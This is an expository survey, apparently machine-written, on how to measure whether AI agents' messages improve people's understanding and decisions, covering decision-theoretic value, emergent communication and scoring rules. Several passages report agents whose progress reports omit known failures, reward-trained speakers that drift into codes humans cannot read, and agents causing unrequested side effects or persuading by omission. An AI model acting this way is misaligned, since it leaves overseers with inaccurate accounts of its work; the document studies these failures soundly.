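# Measuring whether AI agents' messages improve human understanding and action

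## What it means for an AI agent's message to help someone

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. It is usually a large language model with access to tools. It can read files, run code, browse the web, send email and buy things. The person who set the task sees little of this work. She mainly sees the agent's messages, which can be plans to approve, questions, advice, explanations or reports that the job is done. In these messages, the agent is the speaker and the person is the listener.

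As agents take on longer tasks, people rely more on the agents' messages and less on checking the work themselves. Developers therefore want to train agents to communicate well, and researchers want to find out whether the messages help people. Both groups first need to decide what it means for a message to help, and there are at least four defensible answers.

Suppose card payments start failing on a small web shop whose owner updated its software yesterday. She asks an agent to investigate. It reads the server logs and sends her a short report saying that the failures began after the update, that the update changed the checkout page, and that she should undo it. Undoing the update would also remove changes she needs, so she has to decide whether to follow the advice.

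One can ask of that report whether the shop recovered, whether the owner's beliefs about the cause became more accurate, whether she could handle the next failure herself, and whether she was satisfied.

The answers can easily differ. Suppose the agent blames the update, but the real fault lies with the payment company, whose engineers repair it while the owner is undoing the update. The shop recovers, and she now believes the wrong explanation more firmly than before. If the agent instead correctly blames the payment company, her beliefs improve, but the shop stays down because she can't fix the fault from her side. In a third case, the agent gets the cause right and sales resume, but when she has to manage without the agent next month, she doesn't know which log to open. A report that walked her through the evidence might have prepared her better, but she might well have resented reading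 it while customers were leaving. In all of these cases she could be satisfied or dissatisfied, since a brief and confident report is pleasant to receive whether or not it is right.

Depending on the question, a message counts as helpful if the shared task goes better, if it improves people's beliefs and decisions, if people understand more afterward, or if its recipients judge that it helped.

Different measures of help can give conflicting results with real people too. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and some with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent produced a more accurate game, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code and were not clearly better at extending it once the agent was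 gone. They recognised that they understood less, and preferred the agent anyway. A researcher who had measured only the game's accuracy, or only the students' preference, would have called the agent a success. The agent mostly gave students code, along with summaries of its edits, so the experiment is evidence about agents' help in general more than about their messages.

### The steps from message to result

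For the agent's investigation to help the shop recover, the agent has to know something and say it, and the owner has to take it in, believe it, decide what to do, and act. A failure at any of these steps is enough to spoil the result, and the remedy depends on which step failed.

The agent may lack relevant information. For example, it may never have checked the payment company's status page, or the owner may have forgotten to tell it that she changed a setting by hand.

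An agent may also fail to report information it has. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested this on agents that repair software. During the work, they asked the agents questions with known answers about what had failed, what workaround they had adopted and what risk remained. The agents answered 93.6% correctly. A separate language model scored 52.0% on such questions when it read only the agents' routine reports to the user, and 92.7% when it could read the full record of the work. Even after repairs that had passed hidden tests, the gap was 34.8 points. In one case, an agent had noticed that changing a password and then visiting the site from another device could crash the site instead of logging the user out, but its progress reports did not convey this. Two people reviewed a sample of the missing items, and both most often found that the report mentioned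 the matter in too little detail to answer the question, instead of omitting it entirely. Because the readers were models, these figures measure what the reports contain, and a busy person may learn less from the reports.

Whether someone has understood a message is harder to observe, because people judge their own understanding poorly. Of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.0% believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour. The people interviewed were much less sure, and neither group was tested.

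The owner may dismiss a correct report or believe a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied the second problem. Forty-six physicians made 736 paired decisions with a model whose answers or citations were sometimes wrong, which the invitation had not disclosed. According to the title, the model improved their accuracy but also led to false reliance. Average accuracy can improve even when the messages make some decisions worse.

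Then there is the decision. An owner who has the cause right may still misjudge whether lost sales outweigh lost work. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, offer a way to tell this failure from the earlier ones. They work on charts, but the method carries over to messages. They take the choices that people made and calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would score who saw only those choices and responded to each in the best possible way. If that score is high and the people's own score is low, the people had extracted the information and then misused it. If both are low, the information never got through. (Acting can go wrong as well: she may undo the wrong update.)

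In a medical trial, relevant information was lost at several steps. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a health problem and asked them which conditions might explain it and where they should seek care. Given the full description, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 opened with incomplete information. The participants' final answers contained a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The three models date from 2024 and newer ones know more, so the percentages will not apply to them. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would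 do better with real users or would only widen the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with users.

### The no-message baseline

Judging the 34.5% requires knowing how the same people would have done without the models. Bean and colleagues therefore included a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming conditions correctly that the people using models had, and did about equally well at choosing where to seek care. Although many of the models' messages contained a correct suggestion, on average they did not help people do better on either task.

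The no-message baseline is what the same people would have believed, decided or done without the message. Every claim that a message helped is a comparison with this baseline, even when the comparison is unstated. "The report helped her fix the shop" implies that without the report, the shop would have stayed broken for longer or cost more to fix. If she always undoes the latest update when something breaks, and that would have fixed the shop just as quickly and cheaply, the claim is false, however good the report was. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a message on the same occasion, so researchers have to estimate the baseline, most cleanly by randomly assigning people to receive the message or not.

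"Without the message" can mean with no help at all, with people's usual sources, or with a weaker tool. Balepur and colleagues compared their agent with a limited chatbot because participants who are told not to use AI often use it anyway. Their results therefore don't show how either tool compares with no help.

For decisions with known payoffs, Wu and colleagues give the baseline an exact form. In their example someone must decide each night whether to salt a car park. Failing to salt costs 100 points if it freezes, salting costs 10 if it does not, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. The expected low is always 5 °C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so that the chance of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often. A person who knows these odds and sees no forecast does best never to salt, and loses on average

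0.0796 × 100 = 7.96 points a night,

where 0.0796 is the overall chance of frost. A person who sees the uncertainty and uses it perfectly salts on the two riskier kinds of night, and loses 5.69. The difference, 2.27 points, is the value of the information, and no forecast of this kind can be worth more to someone who already makes the best use of the odds.

The calculation can also show that an experiment is weak. If participants earned a dollar a night minus a cent for each point lost, an ideal participant would expect 92.0 cents without the forecast and 94.3 cents after reading it perfectly, so high earnings would be almost no evidence that the forecast helped. The baseline loss of 7.96 points also assumes an ideal reasoner. Real people without a forecast may lose more, so a message can help them even if they still lose more than 7.96 points. Measuring whether it helped them requires a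 comparison group of real people who didn't receive it.

The car park example also separates the effect of a message's information from the effect of its form. A forecast that gives only the expected low adds nothing to what the person already knows, so its value is zero regardless of design. Forecasts that show the uncertainty as an interval, shading or animated samples all carry the same information, so an ideal reader would gain 2.27 points from each. Human readers may not gain that much, and any difference in their gains across the three formats is an effect of form.

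In the shop, news that the payment company has reported a fault tells the owner something she does not know. A message that sets her own sales records beside the time of the update contains only information she could have looked up, but it saves her the work of putting the two together. An ideal reasoner with unlimited time would have no use for the second message, but the owner on a bad morning might find it more valuable than the first. The fair baseline for the news is the owner without that fact, while the fair baseline for the rearranged records is the owner with the same records and the same amount of time, sorting them out alone.

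Agents' reports could often give more of this second kind of help. When Xu and colleagues let their reader see everything that had appeared on the terminal screen, its score rose from 52.0% to 73.6%. So much of what the reports left out had already appeared there, but in a text nearly four times as long.

### What agents need to convey

What a good message contains depends on the task, but some needs recur. Researchers at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI set them out in December 2024. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, start from an idea of the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan: two parties can communicate only on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share, and they have to keep checking that they still share it. An agent, on this account, needs to convey five things to its user:

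- What it can do. Someone asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset and got a chart of simulated data. The system could browse the web, but not from the place where it ran its code.
- What it is about to do, above all before costly or irreversible steps such as deleting old files.
- What it is doing at the moment, so that the user can step in.
- What side effects it has caused. An agent that books a flight might also sign the user up for a credit card to get a better price.
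- Whether it achieved the goal, which can be laborious to check when the product is a hundred-page survey that may contain invented references.

Three more challenges concern what the user needs to tell the agent: the goal, the user's preferences, and what to do differently next time. The remaining four apply to all communication between them: how to help the user verify the agent's behaviour, how to behave consistently, how much detail to give, and which past exchanges to draw on. Too much detail can keep the user from noticing important information. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a user's social media and reports every small change. Among dozens of updates, the user overlooks the one that matters, which is that the agent has moved a post to coincide with a sensitive industry event.

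The list comes from experience building agents and from earlier literature, and many of its examples are hypothetical. It shows where communication can fail, but not how often. Later work with developers fits it reasonably well. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that supervising coding agents involves, among other things, keeping track of what the agent is doing, what has changed and how the code is evolving.

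In an earlier and more theoretical paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on how AI could help people and machines improve their joint welfare. They treat communication as one of four capabilities that cooperation needs, along with understanding others, making commitments and building institutions. They discuss four difficulties with communication: common ground, mixed motives, teaching, and the limited speed and capacity of the channel. A signal to a rover on Mars, for example, takes between three and 23 minutes, so engineers send the rover general guidance and let it steer itself. Teaching is difficult because a speaker may need to pass on a skill, not just private information.

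Talk can be very effective when both sides want the same thing. In the Stag Hunt game, two players do best if both hunt the stag, but one who hunts it alone does badly. If one player announces "stag" and the other believes it, both have good reason to hunt it. When interests conflict, the speaker has an incentive to mislead, and a listener who knows this may ignore even true statements. Whether an AI agent's messages serve its user depends on how its developers trained it, even though the user and the agent seem to want the same thing. Dafoe and colleagues assign the relation between a person and her own agent mainly to research on AI safety and alignment, and reserve "Cooperative AI" for dealings between parties who each have their own interests.

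### Training by reward

One common way to train an agent is reinforcement learning. The system tries something and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and the training procedure then makes actions that led to high reward more likely and others less likely. Supervised learning, the other main method, instead compares the system's output with a known correct answer. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) illustrates reinforcement learning with a referential game, in which a speaker describes a target so that a listener can pick it out. One neural network receives two pictures, such as a dog and a car, with the car marked as the target, and sends a single symbol. A second network receives the symbol and both pictures and chooses one. If it chooses the car, both networks receive a reward. After many rounds they share a working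 code, although nobody specified what any symbol should mean.

The networks learn whatever earns the reward. Lazaridou and Baroni write that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and that hoping for further virtues is "wishful thinking". Choosing among the four views therefore also means choosing what to train for. An agent rewarded when payments resume may learn to send the owner bare commands. Rewarding the accuracy of her beliefs favours messages that give evidence. If the reward depends on how she copes with the next failure, it may arrive weeks late. Dafoe and colleagues note this problem for all teaching, since one can judge a teacher only after the student has learned. Her rating of the report is available within a minute and easy to collect, but rewarding it favours reports that she likes to read.

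## The view that messages help when the shared task goes better

Some researchers treat language as a tool and judge a speaker by whether the listener succeeds. On this view, the shop owner's agent sent a good report if the report helped the shop start taking payments again sooner. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) traces this idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, J. L. Austin and Herbert Clark, for whom people use words to coordinate with others and make things happen. The paper calls this the functional side of language and distinguishes it from the structural side, which is the grammar and word patterns that a language model picks up from text. A model that knows only the structure can write a fluent, true description of a picture that is useless to someone who has to tell that picture from a similar one.

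The view has practical advantages. Anyone can check whether the shop is taking payments, and the answer doesn't depend on what the owner believed or how she felt about the report. The score also depends on who reads the message, since one full of jargon may help an engineer but not the owner. And if a computer can score the result, developers can use the score as a reward in training.

### How a speaker and a listener train together

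The simplest place to train on success is a referential game. One round of the version that Lazaridou and colleagues used goes like this:

1. The speaker network receives two pictures and the information which of them is the target.
2. It gives a probability to every word it could say next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the message is complete.
3. The listener network receives the message and both pictures, and picks the picture that fits the message best.
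4. Both players score 1 if the listener picked the target and −1 if it didn't.
5. Both networks adjust. The speaker makes the words it has just used more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. The listener learns by supervised learning, because the program knows which picture was right.

The speaker's adjustment follows a rule called REINFORCE, which minimises

−r × Σ log p(word | earlier words, pictures),

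where r is the reward and the sum runs over the words of the message. Suppose a speaker knows only two words, A and B, and is equally likely to say either when the target is a car. It says A, and the listener happens to choose the car. In the simplest such speaker, with a step size of 1, one update raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.73. If the listener had chosen wrongly, the update would have lowered it to 0.27. The random draw is essential, because the speaker can only discover that a message works by trying it.

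Studies differ in how the task's outcome trains the agents. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), a failure leaves the speaker unchanged, while the listener finds out the right answer and learns to imitate the speaker's choice of word. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), agents first learn colour words separately and then play together. Their reward during play is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the right colour, so a narrow miss is penalised less than a confident mistake.

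### Why partners invent private codes

Nothing in this procedure ties a word to its English meaning. The average success of a pair is

Σ P(t) × S(m | t) × L(t | m), summed over all targets t and messages m,

where P(t) is how often t is the target, S(m | t) is the probability that the speaker then sends m, and L(t | m) is the probability that the listener picks t on receiving m. Now swap any two messages in both the speaker's habits and the listener's. The sum stays the same. With ten targets and ten words there are 3,628,800 codes that work perfectly, and training on success gives no reason to prefer the one that English speakers know. Lucky guesses early in training can settle which code the pair ends up with.

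The code doesn't have to divide the world into things people have words for. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which two networks learned to communicate about photographs of some 500 kinds of object. The experimenters then replaced the photographs with patches of random noise, and the networks did nearly as well. Their symbols can't have meant "dog" or "car", and probably conveyed how the two images' surface properties compared. Two networks that compare average brightness, for instance, might need only two symbols for the whole game.

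This may be harmless between machines, but a person who receives such a message has never played the game, so she can't tell from the pair's high score how well she would do.

### The 2020 test with human listeners

Lazaridou and colleagues measured how much the two scores can differ. They used synthetic cartoon scenes with captions written by people. Many of the scenes showed two children called Mike and Jenny. They made an easy set of picture pairs and a difficult set, in which the two pictures were more alike.

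They first had people play both roles. When the human speaker passed on one of the target's captions at random, the human listener found the target in 81% of difficult rounds. A speaker who could see both pictures and pick the most useful caption brought this to 97%. All the captions were ordinary human English, so the 16 points came from knowing what the listener had to tell apart. (With 50 rounds in each condition, the size of that gap is rough.)

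The researchers then trained several speakers. They tested each one with the listener that had trained alongside it and with people, collecting 400 human answers per speaker. On the difficult pairs, where guessing gives 0.50, they found:

| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Human captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
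| Captions first, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Captions first, then reward, with a penalty for straying from the captioning model | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Captions and reward at the same time, with little weight on captions | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Captioning model frozen; reward trains a part that chooses among 20 of its captions | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| The same, but the choosing part also predicts which picture a listener would pick | 0.83 | 0.86 |

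The speaker that learned from reward alone did best with its partner and no better than chance with people. The third row is more troubling for anyone who hopes to improve a language model this way. That speaker could already caption pictures, and training it on success raised its score with its partner but lowered its score with people from 0.78 to 0.62. A developer who tracked only the partner's score would have thought the training was working. Sampling error on 400 answers is about four or five points either way, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

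These networks were tiny by current standards and the specific numbers are out of date, but the ways the speakers failed are still instructive. Lazaridou and colleagues call it structural drift when the grammar breaks down, as in one speaker's "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, a word changes its meaning, as when one speaker came to use "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, a person and the speaker's partner interpret the same message differently.

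Pragmatic drift can happen even when every message is fluent and true. In one experiment, the speaker could send only captions that people had written for the target picture. When reward trained only the part that chose the caption, the training partner succeeded in 88% of rounds and people in 92%. When reward also adjusted the visual systems of both networks, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, yet the partner chose correctly. The pair had settled on some extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target was the darker image.

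To detect this sort of drift in an agent built on a modern language model, researchers have to test its messages on people. The agent starts out with fluent English, so checking its grammar or the truth of its sentences would not reveal the drift.

### Keeping the code human

One remedy in the table is to use human language as well as reward, but the results depend heavily on how the two are combined. If reward can change the captioning model itself, the model tends to lose some of its language ability, and a penalty for drifting from the original model prevents only part of that loss. Freezing the model and using reward to choose among its captions worked best with people. However, this limits the speaker to captions the frozen model proposes. Lazaridou and colleagues expected this to become a problem with more general language models, whose suggestions might all be irrelevant to the task.

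Another remedy is to freeze the listener so that it can't learn a new meaning for "Mike has a hat". The researchers trained a listener on well-chosen human captions, froze it, and used it only to reward the speakers. Three of the four speakers retrained this way did better with people than before, by one to six points, and the fourth did three points worse. All four still scored higher with the frozen listener than with people, in one case by 12 points, so a speaker can also adapt to the peculiarities of a listener that never changes.

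Researchers can also give each speaker many partners, so that a meaning that only one partner knows brings little reward. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) argue in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* that a fixed group of partners isn't enough, because with enough training they all adapt to one another and share a private code. They therefore let the group grow. A speaker and a listener first learn from 5,000 human captions. A "meta-listener" then trains to adapt quickly to every speaker collected so far. The newest speaker trains with this meta-listener, then on the human captions again, and joins the collection as an additional speaker, after which the cycle repeats. The same procedure with the roles reversed produces a meta-speaker.

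Gupta and colleagues ran the procedure five times and paired speakers from one run with listeners from another. Success barely fell, whereas agents from a fixed population did noticeably better with their own partners than with strangers. In 1,000 games with human listeners, their speaker did better than the earlier methods they compared it with, but not as well as two people playing together.

Agents' success with unfamiliar partners from other runs doesn't by itself give their messages human meanings, since every run used human captions at the start and in each cycle. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier populations learned to communicate with unfamiliar agents in simple artificial languages but still failed to adapt to natural language. Training with varied partners discourages codes that only one partner understands, but the human meanings have to come from human data.

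### Letting the person join the convention

In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, nobody played two games in a row with the same agent, to keep people from getting used to an agent's oddities, such as calling cats onions. But people who regularly work together form their own conventions and benefit from them. Someone who has given a visitor full directions to a patio on the eighth floor can just say "the patio" next time. Such shorthand is a problem mainly for listeners who didn't help create it.

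In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained speakers to build such shorthand with whoever is listening. In their game, the speaker and listener see the same four images, and each image is the target five times over 20 rounds. Both can draw on earlier rounds, so descriptions can get shorter.

Rewarding only success gives a speaker no reason to be brief. Lazaridou and Baroni report that networks in one referential game used their longest messages for the most frequent targets, the reverse of the pattern in human languages, because a long message takes a network no extra effort and is easier to tell from others. Vaduguru and colleagues therefore rewarded success and penalised length. They had a speaker model propose four messages for each target and recorded which ones led a listener model to the right image. The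 shortest successful message counted as better than any that was longer or had failed. If messages of 12, 9 and 7 words succeed and one of 5 words fails, the 7-word message beats the other three. Training on these comparisons made the speaker more likely to produce the preferred messages.

When messages are compared this way, a failed message is never preferred, however short it is, and length only decides between messages that work. A single numerical reward would require deciding how many extra words are as bad as a failure, and this comparison avoids that choice.

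The researchers recruited 65 people to play with photographs and 60 to play with tangrams, which are abstract silhouettes without obvious names. Each person played one game with the new speaker and one with a comparison speaker, which was either a model trained only for success or one with no training in the game's back-and-forth. People saw the right answer after every guess, so they could learn the speaker's habits.

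Over a game with photographs, the new speaker's messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition of an image, people also responded faster to this speaker than to the comparison speakers. The speaker trained for success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer. In games with a model as the listener, a speaker trained only to be brief fell to near chance with photographs. People who had played with photographs showed no clear preference between the two speakers they had met.

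The wordy speaker helped more if we count only correct answers. We can prefer the brief one only if we treat the listener's time as part of the task. Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that brevity can conflict with other aims. An agent could persuade a customer to buy a product in very few words by leaving out something important about it. In their game, a speaker who leaves out something important loses because the listener guesses wrong, but a customer who buys the product may never find out what the agent omitted.

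### Learning from where listeners look

A reward for success arrives once per message and doesn't show which words helped the listener succeed. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to get a more detailed signal from people's gaze. When someone looking at a photograph hears "man in pink shirt", their gaze moves towards the man as the words come in. Once it has settled on him, any further words are probably unnecessary.

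The researchers couldn't track a person's eyes through thousands of training rounds, so they first trained a model to predict gaze. It learned from 16,982 eye-tracking recordings of people listening to descriptions. The speaker, a vision-language model called Molmo, then described an object in a photograph, and the gaze model estimated where a listener would look after each word.

Wright and Suhr tried four ways of turning these estimates into rewards. One of them gives each word the share of the original distance to the target that it removes:

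reward for a word = (distance before the word − distance after it) ÷ distance at the start.

If the gaze starts 200 pixels from the target, "man" brings it to within 120 pixels, and "pink" brings it the rest of the way, then the two words get rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. A message's rewards can't total more than 1, so words after the gaze reaches the target add nothing. Another version rewards every word in the message if the estimated gaze touches the target at any point.

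About 600 people took part in the final test (the paper gives both 586 and 633). They heard descriptions of objects in 800 photographs and clicked on what they thought the speaker meant. Three people judged each description, and it counted as a success if at least two clicked on the target.

| Speaker | Success with people | Words | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
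| Gaze: reward for moving closer | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze: reward for touching the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Success only, without gaze | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Descriptions written by people | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's abstract reports that messages shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0 and that success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, but these results come from different speakers. One speaker's messages became far shorter with about the same success rate, and another's became moderately shorter with a higher success rate. Both speakers improved on the original model.

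Whether the shortest gaze speaker is better than the speaker trained for success alone again depends on how bad a failure is. The speaker trained for success alone used 14.1 more words and succeeded 10.5 percentage points more often, or about 134 extra words for each failure it avoided. Few people would listen to that many words just to click on the right shirt, but the shop owner might gladly read them to avoid throwing away her changes needlessly.

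It is also unclear how much of the gain depended on gaze. When Wright and Suhr rewarded success and penalized the speaker for each word, its descriptions shrank from 19.7 words to 9.5, while its success with a model listener hardly changed (61.9% to 61.1%). On a measure that combines success and length, this speaker came very close to the best one trained with gaze rewards. They did not run that comparison with people. Training on human-written descriptions did better still with the model listener. About 88 examples were enough to reach 60.3% success with 3.3-word descriptions, and adding gaze rewards afterwards made the result worse. Two of the four test sets came from the same collection as those examples, which probably helped. With two other vision-language models, the gaze rewards gave mixed results, which Wright and Suhr attribute to settings they had tuned only for Molmo.

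People's own descriptions succeeded more often than those of any trained speaker, and they were shorter than those of any speaker in the table. At least in this task, a speaker seems to learn more about human listeners from a few human examples than from extensive practice with artificial listeners.

### When the agent can do the task itself

In all of these games, the speaker can't click on the picture, so the agents can succeed only through the message. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that this changes when communication is only an aid to some other goal. The agents may then succeed without really using their messages, so message use has to be measured separately.

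Many AI agents are in this position. Suppose the shop owner's agent has permission to undo the update, and its developers reward it when payments resume. If acting alone is more likely to fix the fault than explaining it to her, training will teach the agent to act alone. It may still send a report afterwards, but the reward won't depend on what the report contains. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the direction that would make the chosen message more likely. Those directions average to zero over all the messages the agent might have sent, so when every message earns the same reward, the expected update to the agent's reporting is also zero. This training therefore has no systematic effect on whether the report is excellent, vague or false.

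Penalising length would make things worse, because an agent that has already repaired the shop would score best by sending no message. This problem doesn't arise in the referential game, where even the shortest successful message has to identify the target.

A measure of task success would also give full marks to the successful but poorly reported repairs that Xu and colleagues found.

Someone who holds the task view can reply that the developers chose the wrong task. If they rewarded the agent on jobs where the person has to take the last step, the messages would matter again. This reply seems right, though limited, and such jobs are common. For example, the owner has to decide whether to give up her changes, and giving the agent more permissions can't settle that.

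But a referential game has a marked target that both players want the listener to find, and her decision has no such target. She might reasonably keep the changes and accept a day of lost sales, or undo the update and find that the payment company was at fault. Whether the shop recovers is a poor guide to whether the report helped her choose well, because luck also affects the outcome. Scoring the message would require asking what she had reason to believe when she chose, and how good her choice was given that.

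## The view that messages help when they improve beliefs and decisions

One can separate the shop owner's judgment from her luck by measuring how well people choose on average when they receive reports like hers. On this view, a message's value is how much it improves those choices, scored against the facts. Better beliefs count because they lead to better choices, including ones the sender could not foresee.

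The idea comes from decision theory. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply it to explanations of what AI models do. They object that researchers often judge explanations by abstract properties, such as faithfulness to the model's workings, or by whether users say they are clear, without first deciding what the explanations are for.

### What a message is worth

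Guo and colleagues start from a decision problem. It has a set of possible states, exactly one of which is true, and a set of actions. A utility function scores every combination of action and state. The problem also includes probabilities for how often each state occurs and what information comes with it.

In their example, a physician decides whether a patient should have a biopsy. The state is whether the patient is ill. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, while skipping it scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. Suppose that 30% of patients are ill. A physician who knows only this does best to skip every biopsy, which averages 0.50, because ordering one for every patient would average 0.30.

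Now suppose that an AI agent examines each scan and sends the physician a verdict that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. Among 1,000 patients, 300 are ill, and the agent correctly flags 240 of them. It also wrongly flags 140 of the 700 healthy ones. A flagged patient is therefore ill with probability 240 ÷ 380, or 63%, and a biopsy is the better choice. Of the 620 patients it doesn't flag, about 10% are ill, and skipping is better. A physician who follows this policy averages

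(240 × 1 + 140 × 0 + 620 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.55.

As in the car park example, the value of the information is the difference between the two scores, 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. A verdict that was always right would raise the score to 0.65, so no message about the illness can be worth more than 0.15.

Messages can usually be right without improving decisions. If the verdicts were right 70% of the time, the flagged patients would be 210 ill and 210 healthy ones. Doing a biopsy on them would then be no better than skipping it, so the physician could ignore the messages without losing anything. If the verdicts were right only 60% of the time, a physician who followed them all would average 0.45 and would do better never to read them. Anyone who defers to advice regardless of its quality risks doing worse than they would without it.

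People also underuse good advice. Suppose the physician acts on only 60% of the positive verdicts from the 80% agent, and which ones she acts on is unrelated to who is ill. She then averages 0.53, gaining 0.03 of the available 0.05.

### Potential value and actual effect

Guo and colleagues define three quantities that researchers often run together.

The theoretic value is the gap between the best score attainable with all the information about a case and the best attainable with none. It is 0.05 if the agent's verdict is the physician's only information. Researchers can calculate the theoretic value before recruiting participants. If it is tiny, telling cases apart barely matters for the decision, and no explanation can help much. For a dataset of chest X-rays, with skipping a biopsy again worth 0.5, Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the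 best score attainable with no information about the patient.

The human-complementary value is the part of that potential that people's own decisions don't already capture. To estimate it, researchers first record what people decide without the explanation. They then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do by seeing only those decisions, as Wu and colleagues did for charts, and compare the result with the best score attainable from all the facts. A single message can be valued in the same way. Suppose the physician's unaided verdicts are also right 80% of the time. If she and the agent rely on the same sign in the scan and always agree, the agent's message adds nothing. If their mistakes are independent, an ideal decision-maker who saw both verdicts would order a biopsy only when both were positive, and would average 0.582. The message is then worth 0.032, the difference between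 that score and the 0.55 attainable from her verdicts alone.

The behavioural value is the causal effect of giving people the message on their average score. It is measured by assigning the message at random and comparing average scores with and without it. If the physician would otherwise never order a biopsy, the message that she follows 60% of the time has a behavioural value of 0.03. The behavioural value can be negative, and it can also exceed the theoretic value. A physician who would otherwise order a biopsy for everyone scores 0.30 alone and 0.53 with the message, a gain of 0.23 from information worth at most 0.05. Telling her that only 30% of such patients are ill would also have produced most of that gain. Guo and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a badly designed task.

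Comparing the quantities can narrow down why a message fails to help. The decision may not depend much on the facts, people may already know what the message contains, or they may not be using it. But the comparison depends on having the right utilities. The physician who ignores four positive verdicts in ten might be careless, or she might think a needless biopsy is worse than the researcher's scoring assumes. A researcher can look up whether the patient was ill, but has to learn how bad a needless biopsy is from the people who live with the result, just as only the shop owner can say how much her changes are worth to her.

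### Why explain facts that people already have?

Guo and colleagues calculate the value of a model's explanation to an ideal reasoner who already has all the facts about a case and the model's prediction. If the explanation is computed from those same facts and that prediction, its value is zero. This result seems at first to rule out most explanations as helpful.

An ideal reasoner knows how often each state occurs with each set of facts. Since the facts and the prediction determine the explanation, she could have worked it out herself, and seeing it doesn't change her probabilities. For any strategy that uses the explanation, there is another that uses only the facts and gets the same score. The same reasoning applies to the prediction if she can already see everything the model used to make it.

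So anyone who offers such an explanation assumes that its reader is not an ideal reasoner. Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can help such a reader. Some people perceive the facts imprecisely. For example, a radiologist may miss a faint mark on a scan, and an explanation that points to it saves her from having to search for it. Other people have accurate beliefs but choose inconsistently, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation can help them judge whether the prediction is right in this case, and so whether to adopt it instead of working out the choice themselves.

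Both kinds of reader need some prior knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how the facts relate to the illness, or how often the model is right, has nothing to check an explanation against. She needs a message that directly conveys how likely the prediction is to be correct.

The proof applies only to the part of an agent's report that rearranges what the user could have read herself. The value of that part depends entirely on her limits. The same report can therefore help one reader much more than another, even if both have the same access to the facts, and testing it on experts may reveal little about how much it helps novices.

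### Scoring beliefs

When there is no single decision to score, researchers can ask people for probabilities and score those instead. But a badly chosen scoring rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose the physician is 70% sure that a patient is ill, and her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she states 70%, but 0.70 if she states 100%.

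A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to do better by stating a probability other than the one she believes. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a lower expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, is strictly proper. For the same physician the expected scores are:

- for stating 70%: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61
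- for stating 90%: 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.76

Stating 100% has an expected score of minus infinity, because there is a 30% chance that she has called the truth impossible.

Guo and colleagues explain that every decision problem defines a proper scoring rule, which gives a belief the score of the action that would be best for someone who held it. In the biopsy problem, beliefs of 10% and 45% both lead to no biopsy, so they get the same score under this rule, but their logarithmic scores are very different. Which rule is more suitable depends on whether the belief will also be used for other decisions. When skipping a biopsy scored 0.5, messages from the agent that was right 70% of the time had no value. If skipping scored 0.4, the same messages would raise the best attainable average score from 0.40 to 0.442.

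The sender of a message often doesn't know the reader's stakes, so Guo and colleagues also compare sources of information across every threshold at which a person might switch between two actions. If one source is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much for any decision about that question.

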